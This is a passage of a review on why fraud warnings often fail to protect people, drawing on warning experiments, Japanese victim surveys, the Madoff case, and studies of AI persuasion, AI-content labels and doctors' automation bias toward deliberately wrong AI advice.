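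Daiku and colleagues designed an experiment around this problem, partly to explain a Japanese police finding that most scam victims already knew how the scam worked. They invented a warning so that participants could not have met it before. In what seemed to be a practice questionnaire, about half of the participants read that people become gullible when they see white letters on a black background, and that con artists exploit this. The others read about a real psychological effect. Everyone then had 60 seconds to look at a white-on-black advertisement for bottled water. The researchers told some participants to read it carefully and gave the rest sums to do at the same time, such as deciding whether 56 − 17 is larger than 8 × 5.

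The 162 participants whose answers the team analysed rated how far the advertiser was trying to manipulate them, from 1 to 7.

| Average rating of manipulation | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 5.01 | 4.20 |
| Did sums while reading | 4.47 | 4.35 |

The warning raised the rating by 0.8 points among careful readers and by only 0.1 among distracted ones. Careful readers who had received the warning were also less willing to buy the water than those who had not (2.33 against 3.26 out of 7), while the warning made little difference among distracted readers.

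When asked afterwards, 96% of the warned participants recognized the name of the made-up effect, and about two thirds could describe it as something to watch out for. Their scores on these memory tests had no clear relation to how manipulative they thought the advertisement was. Their ratings were related to how much they said the earlier questionnaire had come to mind while they were reading, and this accounted for the difference between careful and distracted readers. People can evidently remember a warning without thinking of it when it would help.

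This is a useful account of why warnings fail, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiment measured perceived manipulation in an advertisement for water, and nobody lost or risked any money. The interaction between warning and attention explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, and a small pilot study had not found it. Participants reported what had come to mind only after they had seen the advertisement and could guess what the questionnaire had been for, which may have influenced their answers. The warning was also false, and the careful readers became suspicious of an advertisement because of its colour scheme. The experiment therefore shows that a remembered warning creates suspicion, but gives no evidence that it helps people tell honest offers from dishonest ones.

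After the postal trial, Langton and colleagues surveyed the households and wrote that about 60% of respondents in the two warned groups recalled the letter. But their table shows that about 60% said they did not recall it and only about a third said they did. Only a quarter of households replied, and the person who filled in the survey may not have been the one who opened the post. Still, if most people had forgotten an official letter about their own loss within months, we would expect the letter to have only a modest effect. The Burke trial also fits this explanation, because the reminder helped people keep some knowledge and some resistance.

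### Warnings that made no measurable difference

Forgetting doesn't fully explain why warnings fail, because some fail even when they are in plain view. The Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group describes a 2017 study in which a friendly researcher asked people in a shopping area to fill in a questionnaire that requested personal information. Each page had a warning at the top never to share personal data or bank details. People given the warning were not significantly less likely to give their bank account number than people who were not. They may have overlooked the warning or decided that it didn't apply to the researcher.

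In another study that the group reviewed, participants received a leaflet on technical support scams, in which a caller claims that the target's computer has a fault. Two weeks later, they were no better at resisting a staged scam of this kind than people who had received no leaflet. The researchers had also given them a holder for their identity card with a further warning on it, but more than half still entered a number from the back of the card when the staged scam required it. The benefit of computer security courses disappeared within a month in one study and within six months in another.

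Many organizations warn people by sending everyone a single message. Jensen and colleagues studied one such warning, which the Danish bank Spar Nord sent through its online banking system to customers over 40 in September 2020. It warned them about callers pretending to be from the bank, the tax authorities or the police, and asked them to hang up on anyone who wanted the code for their national digital login. This was not a randomized trial, so the researchers compared customers above and below the age limit, before and after the message, using records of 247 customers who had been defrauded and 1,200 who had not.

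None of the study's statistical models found a significant effect of the warning. The warning was relevant to most of the cases, since criminals obtained login details by telephone in 149 of the 247. However, a study with 247 victims could easily miss a benefit as large as the one in the postal trial. Some customers under 40 also received the message and some over 40 did not, which would make any effect harder to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that mass messages do nothing, but it does not support the belief that they work.

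Jensen and colleagues suggest several reasons why such a message might fail, including that many customers may never have noticed it. One of the bank's fraud experts raised a problem specific to impersonation scams. The bank and the police tell customers not to trust callers who claim to be from the bank or the police, but customers who heed these warnings because they trust the sender may also trust a fraudster who claims to be that sender. Some recipients in the postal trial instead worried that the official letter was fake.

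### How much protection, and for how long

The size of the benefit depends heavily on what researchers measured and when.

| Warning | Outcome | Time since the last warning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One online lesson | Stated interest in fraudulent offers | None | About 40% lower |
| One online lesson | Same | Six months | No detectable effect |
| Lesson and reminder | Same | Three months | 9.5% lower |
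| One letter | Payments that inspectors intercepted | Up to four months | 8.3% lower, within the range of chance |
| Repeated mailings | Same | From none to about two and a half months | 17.9% lower |
| Bank's mass message | Known fraud cases | Up to six months | No detectable effect |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, since a fall in average interest on a ten-point scale is different from a fall in the number of people who pay. Warnings do seem to protect some people, but the protection is partial and fades. The 40% reduction measured minutes after a lesson is a poor guide to the effect of a warning months later. A reduction of between a tenth and a fifth is more realistic for people who receive repeated warnings. That could still be worthwhile, because a letter or a video costs very little compared with the losses it might prevent.

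The evidence is more mixed on whether a warning protects people only against the scheme it describes. Scheibe and colleagues found more outright refusals when the warning matched the scam, but a warning about a different scam also reduced clear acceptance, and the benefit of that warning lasted longer. Burke and colleagues taught tactics rather than particular schemes. At six months, their results were much the same when they counted only offers new to participants, so the lesson carried over to new frauds. All of those offers were investments, however, so the trial did not test whether a lesson on false scarcity would help someone deal with a caller claiming to be from the tax office.

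None of these trials changed the pitch in response to the warning. Some pitches were printed, and the mock telemarketer offered everyone the same grant. Real fraudsters can ask what a target has heard and explain it away. The Advisory Group cites interviews with people who had bought gift cards to pay a scammer. They had seen the signs posted in the shops to warn customers, but the scammers had coached them to ignore the signs.

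## Victims who had been warned or were experts

Researchers in the trials warned people and counted how many then complied, whereas the Japanese police asked people who had lost money what they had known beforehand. In a survey from the 2009 police white paper, cited by Daiku and colleagues, 70.7% of victims had known the method used on them, and 67.4% had not considered at the time that they might be dealing with a scam. Daiku and colleagues concluded that most victims had forgotten the warnings. But victims who remembered a warning and thought it did not apply to the call they were on would have given the same answers.

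### What Japanese victims had known

Japanese police use the term "special fraud" for scams in which strangers phone or write to people, posing as relatives, officials or companies. The best known is the "It's me" scam, in which the caller pretends to be a son or grandson who needs money at once. Newspapers, broadcasters and police have publicized it for years, yet such scams reached a ten-year high in 2018, according to Nippon.com's *It's Me Again*. That total doesn't show whether the publicity worked, because nobody knows how many people would have paid without it.

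*Results of a Survey of Telephone Fraud Victims in 2025* (Nagano Prefectural Police, 2026) covers 226 of the 276 people who lost money to special fraud in the prefecture that year. All 226 had heard of the "It's me" scam, in which a caller pretends to be the victim's grandson. Far fewer had heard of other kinds, such as demands for invented bills (58%), false promises of a tax or medical refund (40%) and bogus financial products (8%). The police did not publish which scam each victim fell for, so some may have known about the "It's me" scam but lost money to a different one, such as a caller posing as a police officer. Seven victims said they believed the caller because he showed them a police badge or an arrest warrant.

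In the Shiga Prefectural Police's *Points for Preventing Fraud from a Survey of Victims* (2023), 100 of 104 victims had known that special fraud existed, but only 23 of those 100 had known the method used on them, much lower than the national figure of 70.7%. The Aichi Prefectural Police (2022) found that, among people defrauded in 2021, 92.5% of "It's me" victims and 65.2% of refund-scam victims had known the method. These figures must vary partly because the mix of scams differed, and probably also because "know" can mean having heard the name of a scam or being able to say what the caller will do next.

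In an earlier survey by Kagoshima prefecture, about 84% of 106 victims had received a warning about this kind of fraud. The Kagoshima Prefectural Police's later *Survey of Victims of Telephone, Investment and Romance Fraud* (2026) suggests that such warnings did not explain in detail how the fraud worked, or that people did not take the details in. Of 74 respondents, 53 attributed their loss partly to knowing about the fraud but not the details of how it worked, and only two had never heard of it. Victims may prefer this explanation to a more embarrassing one, but it agrees with the Shiga figures.

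In Nagano, 204 of the 226 victims had also thought that they would not be fooled. When the police asked why, 118 said they had been confident of seeing through a scam, and 80 said they had thought fraud had nothing to do with them. Only the 118, about half of all the victims, were clearly overconfident. The 80 may never have considered how well they would resist a scam, and would have had little reason to pay attention to a warning.

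### What the share of informed victims can show

The police figures, like other lists of known victims, leave out everyone who received the same call and did not pay. Suppose fraudsters call 1,000 people, 900 of whom know about the scam. If 2% of those who know about it pay, and 8% of those who do not, there will be 18 victims who knew and 8 who did not. About 70% of the victims will have known about the scam, even though knowing about it reduced a person's risk of paying by three quarters.

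Calculating how much being informed protects people requires both the share of victims who were informed and the share of informed people among everyone the fraudsters approached. Dividing the odds of being informed among victims by the odds among everyone approached gives an informed person's risk of being defrauded relative to an uninformed person's. The table shows this calculation for the 70.7% figure.

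| Share of all targets who knew the method | Risk to those who knew it, relative to those who did not |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times as high |
| 70.7% | The same |
| 80% | 0.6 times as high |
| 90% | About a quarter |
| 95% | About an eighth |

When nearly everybody knows of a scam, the calculation is very sensitive to the exact share who do. In Aichi, 92.5% of the victims of the "It's me" scam had known of it. If 98% of the people called had known of it, those who knew ran a quarter of the risk of those who did not. If only 90% had, those who knew ran more risk. A survey would have to be extremely accurate to settle which was true. Knowledge is not sufficient protection, however, since many people who knew the method still paid.

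*Psychologists' Analysis of Special Fraud Victims* (2022), prepared for the Aichi Prefectural Police by two academic psychologists, comes closer to measuring protection because it compares people who were all approached by fraudsters. It covers 397 people defrauded in 2020 and 84 who had seen through an attempt by themselves. The victims were less likely to know the newer methods, such as a caller who says that a bank card needs replacing and sends someone to collect it. They were also more likely to have thought they were safe, more trusting of other people and lonelier. The results suggest that knowing the methods protects people, but the group of 84 is small. The comparison also probably overstates the effect, because people who tell the police about a scam they spotted may be unusually well informed.

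The victims' confidence also needs to be compared with that of older people in general. In September 2020, Osaka prefecture's *Osaka Q-Net Survey on Preventing Special Fraud* asked 1,000 residents aged 60 and over whether they expected to become victims. Of these, 65.4% thought they would not, or probably would not, and 17.7% did not know. Among those with an opinion, the share who felt safe was 79%, compared with 98% among the Nagano victims. Victims may therefore have been more confident than other older people, but the questions differed, and the Nagano victims were recalling their earlier beliefs after being defrauded.

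*Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* (Ueno, Arakawa and colleagues, 2022), a small study in Kyoto, found the same difference using one questionnaire. It compared 56 victims with 99 people who had never been defrauded. The victims had been more confident that nobody would scam them. They were more likely to live alone, go out rarely and pick up the telephone as soon as it rang. These victims too had to recall how they had felt before the fraud, in some cases a year earlier, and 88% of them were women, compared with 62% of the others.

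### How victims explain a warning away

A case in Japan Post Bank's *Examples of "It's Me" Fraud by Bank Transfer* shows how someone can remember a warning, apply it and still pay. A man called a woman in her fifties, saying he was her son and had a new telephone number. He didn't sound like her son, so she questioned him, and he told her that this was not an "It's me" scam. She reasoned that no criminal would name his own crime, and saved the new number. The next day he called from it to say that he had borrowed money to buy shares and had to repay it that day, and she sent him 980,000 yen.

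In this case the fraud made use of publicity about the scam. The woman knew the scam's name and suspected it at the right moment, but she asked the caller about it. If she had rung her son on his old number, she would probably have discovered the fraud within minutes.

Warnings on a payment screen avoid the problem of forgetting because they appear as the person is about to pay. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 students or graduates aged 18 to 25 in China who had lost money to online scams. By the published percentages, nine of the 17 (52.94%) had seen a warning when they paid, and six had skipped it altogether. Five had wondered why it was there. Two asked the scammer about it and four found their own explanation, so at least one must have done both.

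The victims usually explained that the message was a general notice, not meant for them, or that the payment app had a fault. Some of those who had already lost a lot said that they sometimes suspected the scammer but felt they had to go on believing him, because admitting the fraud would have meant admitting that the money was gone. Knowing more about scams would not necessarily have helped them at that point.

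Wen and colleagues then rewrote the warning and tested it on Alipay, China's largest payment platform. When Alipay's software flagged a transaction as risky, users saw one of three messages. More than 4 million saw the existing notice, headed "Beware of Fraud", which listed several types of scam. A second message, shown to 43,015 users, described the current transaction as "highly likely to be deceptive". The third, shown to 153,470 users, was headed "You may be scammed" and described particular tricks and how to check the order.

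| Message | Frauds per 10,000 warnings | Users who went ahead with a safe payment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing notice | 24 | 94.6% |
| "Highly likely to be deceptive" | 13 | 90.4% |
| "You may be scammed" | 17 | 90.9% |

Wen and colleagues print the fraud rates as 0.24, 0.13 and 0.17, which fit their test statistics only if they are percentages. They report reductions of 62.3% and 45.8%, but those rates give reductions of about 46% and 29%. Even the smaller figures are large effects on real losses, and larger than those in most trials of advance warnings. Warning people that a particular payment might be fraudulent seems to work better than warning them about fraud in general.

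The low rate of fraud among flagged payments also helps explain why the interviewed victims took the warning for a general notice. Only about one in 400 payments that triggered the old message ended in a known fraud. The true share of fraudulent payments was higher, since some people will have heeded the message and some frauds are never discovered, but users who had seen it many times had almost always been right to ignore it. The stronger wording worked partly by overstating the danger. For every 10,000 warnings, it prevented about 11 frauds and led about 420 more people to stop a payment that was apparently safe. If Alipay used it for everyone, people might learn to ignore it too.

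### People who nearly paid

*Near victims* are people who received a fraudulent offer and lost nothing. Asking them what stopped them fills some of the gaps in surveys of victims. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) uses a survey of 2,864 people from a randomly recruited Dutch panel. Respondents described the most memorable attempt to defraud them in 2020 and explained why they had not paid. The researchers sorted the answers of 934 near victims into categories, and a person could fall into several.

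Knowledge of fraud was by far the most common reason, at 69%. Some had read about the scam, and others knew that a bank never asks for details by text message. Twenty-eight percent had noticed a mistake, such as a message from a daughter they did not have, and 26% had not trusted the approach. Only 5.5% mentioned talking to someone else about it, and 4% had looked for information.

What helped people avoid fraud depended on the type of fraud. In attempted phishing, 84% had relied on knowledge of fraud, but in attempted investment fraud only 49% had, and 44% mentioned distrust. For messages supposedly from a relative in need, 47% had noticed that the message did not fit what they knew of their family. One respondent knew that their father would never do that. A public campaign could not have taught them such family knowledge, and a fraudster could not easily find it out.

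Junger and colleagues concluded that knowledge of fraud is the best defence. They report that relying on knowledge multiplied the probability of being a victim by 0.43, while every other strategy raised it by a factor of at least 1.6. The increases for the other strategies come largely from the way they grouped the answers. They classed anyone who mentioned knowledge as using only knowledge, even if that person had also checked with their bank, so the other groups contained only people who had not recognized the fraud for themselves. If the knowledgeable group had fewer losses, the rest had to have more, so the figures do not show that ringing the bank is risky.

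The finding on knowledge is more useful, but it has a related weakness. Someone who wrote that an email was "clearly phishing" was counted as having used knowledge of fraud, although this may show little more than that they recognised it. The near victims and victims had also encountered different types of fraud. A third of the near victims described phishing, whereas more than half of the victims who thought someone could have prevented their loss had paid for fraudulent goods or services. Most people now expect dubious emails, but a fake web shop can look exactly like a real one. Of the victims, 78% had noticed nothing wrong.

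The Japanese police put much more weight on talking to other people. In Nagano, 200 of the 226 victims had consulted nobody before paying. The most common reason was that they believed the caller (138 people), while 27 had no time because they received one call after another, and 25 had been told to keep quiet. Some people surveyed in Kagoshima said the caller had threatened them with arrest if they told their family. In Shiga, 39 of 52 victims realized they had been defrauded only when they spoke to a relative, a bank, the police or someone else.

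The Nara Prefectural Police (2023) found in *Special Fraud Survey Results* that 93.3% of 149 victims had consulted nobody, while 44% of 1,472 people who escaped fraud had consulted someone. This contrast overstates the benefit of consulting someone, because the people who escaped had all contacted the police before losing any money and so were already inclined to ask for help. Still, a second person very plausibly helps in a scam that depends on keeping the victim on the telephone. Of 42 victims in Shiga whom fraudsters had sent to a cash machine, 39 were still on the line with the caller while they used it.

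Some people avoid losing money to fraud for reasons other than good judgement. Of seven people in the 2026 Kagoshima survey who had avoided a loss, one had struggled to work the app and another knew nothing about smartphones.

### Experts who paid

Stephen Greenspan, an American psychologist, published a book on gullibility at about the time Bernard Madoff was arrested in December 2008 for what was then the largest known investment fraud. Greenspan had lost money in the fraud through a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff. His theory, as Wen and colleagues summarize it, attributes gullible behaviour to the situation (including social pressure) and to the person's thinking, personality and emotions. He applied it to himself in a *Wall Street Journal* essay, *Why We Keep Falling for Financial Scams* (2009), blaming his ignorance of finance, his reluctance to do anything about it, and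 his habit of finding advisers who knew more than he did and trusting them.

Greenspan knew a great deal about how people are fooled but could not judge the investment, almost the reverse of the investment victims in the 2006 survey, who knew about finance and perhaps little about persuasion. He also had few signs of manipulation to notice, since nobody rang him with a secret tip or a deadline. People he had good reason to trust recommended the investment in an ordinary way, and they believed in it too.

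Charlotte Cowles wrote a financial advice column for *The Cut*, a New York magazine site. *The Day I Put $50,000 in a Shoe Box and Handed It to a Stranger* (2024) describes a day of phone calls she received from people posing as staff of Amazon, the FTC and the CIA. They told her that criminals had used her identity, that she was under investigation, and that she must not tell her husband. They knew part of her Social Security number. She withdrew the money from her bank and gave it to a man in a car outside her home, believing that the government would keep it safe for her. Her knowledge of savings and credit was of little use, because nobody offered her an investment. Like the Kagoshima victims, she was frightened and had been told to talk to no one.

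Of the three victims, Shan Hanes is the hardest to describe as an expert in the wrong subject. He was chief executive of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Elkhart, Kansas, and had been a leading figure in the state's bankers' association. In 2023 he fell for a scheme in which fraudsters build a relationship with the target and show false profits on a cryptocurrency account. When he ran short of money, he used the bank's, wiring about $47 million in a matter of weeks. The bank failed that July. According to the US Department of Justice, he also took money from his church, an investment club and his daughter's college savings. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

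Banks train their staff to question customers who make transfers like these. Hanes could override the staff who might have questioned his, and the bank's rules on wire transfers did not stop him. A neighbour he asked for a loan of about $12 million reportedly told him that it was a scam. By then he had lost so much that believing the neighbour meant accepting that he had committed a crime as well as lost the money. The Chinese students who went on believing in their scammers were in the same position, with far less at stake.

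We can't tell from these cases how often experts are defrauded, because reporters covered them for the victims' expertise and would be unlikely to cover an expert who recognized a scam and hung up. The cases also provide little evidence for the expert snare, since Greenspan and Cowles, by their own accounts, were deceived through trust and fear rather than flattery.

### Madoff and the regulator

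The Madoff affair is a better test of expertise because many professionals looked at the same offer and reached different conclusions. Madoff was a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange and ran a legitimate share-dealing business. He also managed clients' money through a *Ponzi scheme*, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. By the end, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, almost all of it fictitious.

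Madoff said that he bought a basket of large American shares and used options, which are rights to buy or sell something at a fixed price, to limit both gains and losses. Harry Markopolos, who worked for a Boston investment firm, tried to copy the strategy around 2000 after his employers asked why they could not match the returns. He concluded that the strategy could not have produced them. He took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, and sent longer versions in later years.

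*The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, which Markopolos submitted in 2005, listed about 30 warning signs. Anyone with the right training could check the main arguments. A fund that holds shares should usually lose money when shares fall, even if options soften the loss, but one large fund invested with Madoff had reported only seven losing months in 174. To protect as much money as he was thought to manage, Madoff would have needed more options than existed on the exchange where he might have bought them. He also let the funds that brought him clients keep the large fees that a manager would normally charge. Markopolos thought it just possible that Madoff was trading illegally on knowledge of his customers' orders, but much more likely that he was not trading at all.

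The SEC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency's own conduct, reported in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) that the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008, counting the versions from Markopolos as one. The agency carried out three examinations and two investigations in that time. The Inspector General found no evidence that bribery or personal connections had influenced these inquiries.

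Much of the trouble was that the staff concentrated on whether Madoff was misusing customers' orders, the kind of offence they knew about, and paid much less attention to whether he was trading at all. Two teams from different offices examined him without knowing of each other until Madoff told one of them. Many of the staff were inexperienced. When they caught him in contradictions, they generally accepted his next explanation.

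The Inspector General mainly criticized the SEC for never properly verifying the trades with anyone other than Madoff. One team drafted a request to the NASD for trading data but never sent it, because they decided the data would take too long to go through. Another wrote to a financial institution that Madoff said he used, learned that there had been no activity in the period, and did not follow up. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for American brokers. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected this to expose him. The investigation ended with Madoff agreeing to register as an investment adviser.

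Like the warned victims, the SEC staff had an accurate description of the fraud and explained it away. Some discounted Markopolos because he was neither an investor with Madoff nor an insider, while Madoff was well known and respected in the industry.

### Investors who stayed away

Some professional investors refused to deal with Madoff. Aksia, a firm that advises institutions on hedge funds, told its clients after his arrest that it had steered them away from him. It had found that his auditor, the accountancy firm that was supposed to confirm that the money existed, had a tiny office in a New York suburb and three employees, including a secretary and a partner in his late seventies who lived in Florida. Madoff's own firm also carried out the trades, held the shares and wrote the statements, so no outsider could contradict him. The French bank Société Générale sent a team to see Madoff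 in 2003, and according to *The New York Times* it could not make his figures add up and warned its clients against investing with him.

Aksia's work required less financial knowledge than Markopolos's. A person can ask who audits a fund and visit the auditor's office without understanding options, and many of the people who lost money were just as capable of asking. In this case, refusing to rely on evidence that Madoff controlled seems to have mattered more than knowing more about investments.

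People also seldom detect ordinary lies as they hear them. In a study reviewed by Junger and colleagues, people described how they had discovered that somebody had lied to them. They had detected only 15% of the lies at the time, while 32% of the discoveries came from other people's information and 18% from physical evidence. In laboratory experiments, people who have only the speaker to go on tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. There is little evidence that anyone is well placed to judge a skilled liar by questioning him face to face, though an expert may feel that he is.

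The advisers also had an easier decision than the SEC. An adviser who doubts a fund can choose another without finding out whether the doubts were justified. A regulator has to show that someone has broken the law before it can act, and SEC staff seem to have assumed that fraud was unlikely because it had not been proved. Existing investors had a reason not to pursue their doubts, since their statements from Madoff reported large gains. We also hear mainly about the advisers who were right. Others must have turned down honest managers for equally good reasons, but nobody has counted them.

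Checking with a third party helps only if that party has done some checking itself. Greenspan relied on advisers, who relied on a fund that had trusted Madoff. The Inspector General found that Madoff told hesitant new clients that the SEC had examined his business, which was true.

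## Experiments with AI persuaders, experts and forewarned people

Madoff had to persuade his examiners himself, but an AI system can talk to thousands of people at once, answer an objection in under a second and produce more facts than any salesman could remember. Some recent experiments measured how well AI systems persuade members of the public. Others, mostly in medicine, measured how often professionals notice that an AI system has given them a wrong answer. Neither kind had an AI system try to argue an expert into a mistake.

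### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 members of the public. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, usually for about 15 minutes, with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics.

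The 56 elite debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in listeners' ratings (points) | AI's lead (points) |
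|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Relative to the control group, AI systems moved people by about 13 points, and the debaters moved them roughly two thirds as much. The experts in these experiments were the speakers, and the listeners were ordinary people recruited online, so the results measure how persuasive AI is, not how well an expert listener would resist it.

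Training the human debaters helped little. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance. They trailed the AI systems in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the training and 4.1 after it.

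The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length (a difference of 0.0, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6). Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much each group changed its listeners' views. The amount of information is a plausible source of the AI's advantage, although 13 groups is a small number and the slower AI differed in more than its number of claims.

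In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured what people did rather than their opinions, but giving away part of a small bonus is very different from sending savings to a stranger.

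These effects faded, as the benefit of most fraud warnings does. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared. This would hinder a fraudster little, since the effect has to last only until the victim pays.

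### What the listeners knew

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared listeners by how much they already knew about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew relatively much. The lead could have been smaller among knowledgeable people because the AI persuaded them less or because the humans persuaded them more. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups the team examined.

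The results on accuracy are more discouraging about listeners' ability to protect themselves. An automated fact-checking system assessed the persuaders' claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). False claims were also about as closely linked to changes of opinion as true claims were.

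Someone who knew the subject thoroughly would presumably have caught more of them. Even so, 37 claims in about 15 minutes leave less than half a minute for each, including reading the messages and replying. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counter-arguments. That would fit the Japanese experiment in which a warning did not help people who were doing sums. However, opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the effect of the AI lasted at least as well as that of human persuaders.

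### Labels and disclosures

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people that AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a message by the AI model GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. At random, they saw a note saying that an expert AI model wrote it, a note saying that a human policy expert wrote it, or no note.

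The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The rise was 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points smaller to 1.96 points larger. At the low end of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the label made so little difference.

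Readers' education and prior knowledge of the policy made no clear difference to how the label worked, though this doesn't show whether educated readers were harder to persuade in the first place. Older readers, however, shifted about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. The label also called the AI an "expert", which may have served partly as a recommendation, so a plainer label might reduce persuasion more.

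Earlier research was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of that research, includes an experiment in which people found arguments labeled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what researchers measured. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) similarly summarizes prior studies as showing that disclosure changes people's opinion of AI-written content more readily than it changes what they choose or share.

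Telling people about the purpose of a message seems to work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two disclosure cards for a campaign's chatbot, identical except that one also described the chatbot's persuasive intent and practices. That addition reduced how far the chatbot moved people's views. The estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 policy issues, but the statistical method pulls the estimates towards their average, so this is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be. People who saw the fuller card were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they thought less of the campaign. They did not leave the conversation any earlier, so the card must have changed how they took the arguments.

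This is roughly what Pratkanis's team would have predicted, since a statement of intent gives people a little persuasion knowledge when they need it. But in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a large experiment on online shopping, a similar disclosure had much less effect. A chatbot steered people towards particular books. One group received an explicit warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them throughout. The researchers concluded that such measures appeared insufficient to make the persuasion visible to shoppers. Even after a full explanation of the experiment, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking cash fell by only about five percentage points.

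Shoppers see "Sponsored" labels every day and may have given this one no more attention than Alipay users gave the general fraud notice. Choosing a book also matters little, and they may have been happy with the one they chose. The campaign card was more direct, because its readers learned that the chatbot was there to change their minds. Both measures depend on an operator willing to admit the purpose of the conversation, and a fraudster would not be.

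### Doctors with wrong advice in front of them

Researchers could not score listeners as fooled in the experiments on policy proposals, because those had no right answers. Medical cases do, and researchers use them to study *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of automation bias among doctors in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

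In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was about 28 points if the groups did equally well on the rest. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect was probably larger among those who did.

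Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result cannot show whether the course helped. It does show that doctors could still make many errors after 20 hours of training. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so some of the gap may reflect help that the other doctors missed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports evidence of actual harm from a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Non-specialists and junior trainees were also more likely than others to agree with an AI system's mistakes.

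*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with the same kind of cases, in which all 72 doctors, who had AI training, received suggestions that were wrong in three cases out of six. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other AI models rated the suggestion. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, but the traffic light seems the more likely cause because it gave doctors a reason to doubt a particular answer, whereas a course or a leaflet on scams can only advise people to be careful in general.

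### How much experience protected

Two experiments in breast imaging compared readers at different levels of experience. In the more recent one, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. In the other, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results of this second experiment.

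| Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees, early stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Trainees, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It protected advanced trainees, in their fourth or fifth year, almost completely, but very experienced radiologists in the other experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. It seems unlikely that these trainees are harder to mislead than veterans, so the gap probably comes from how the experiments differed.

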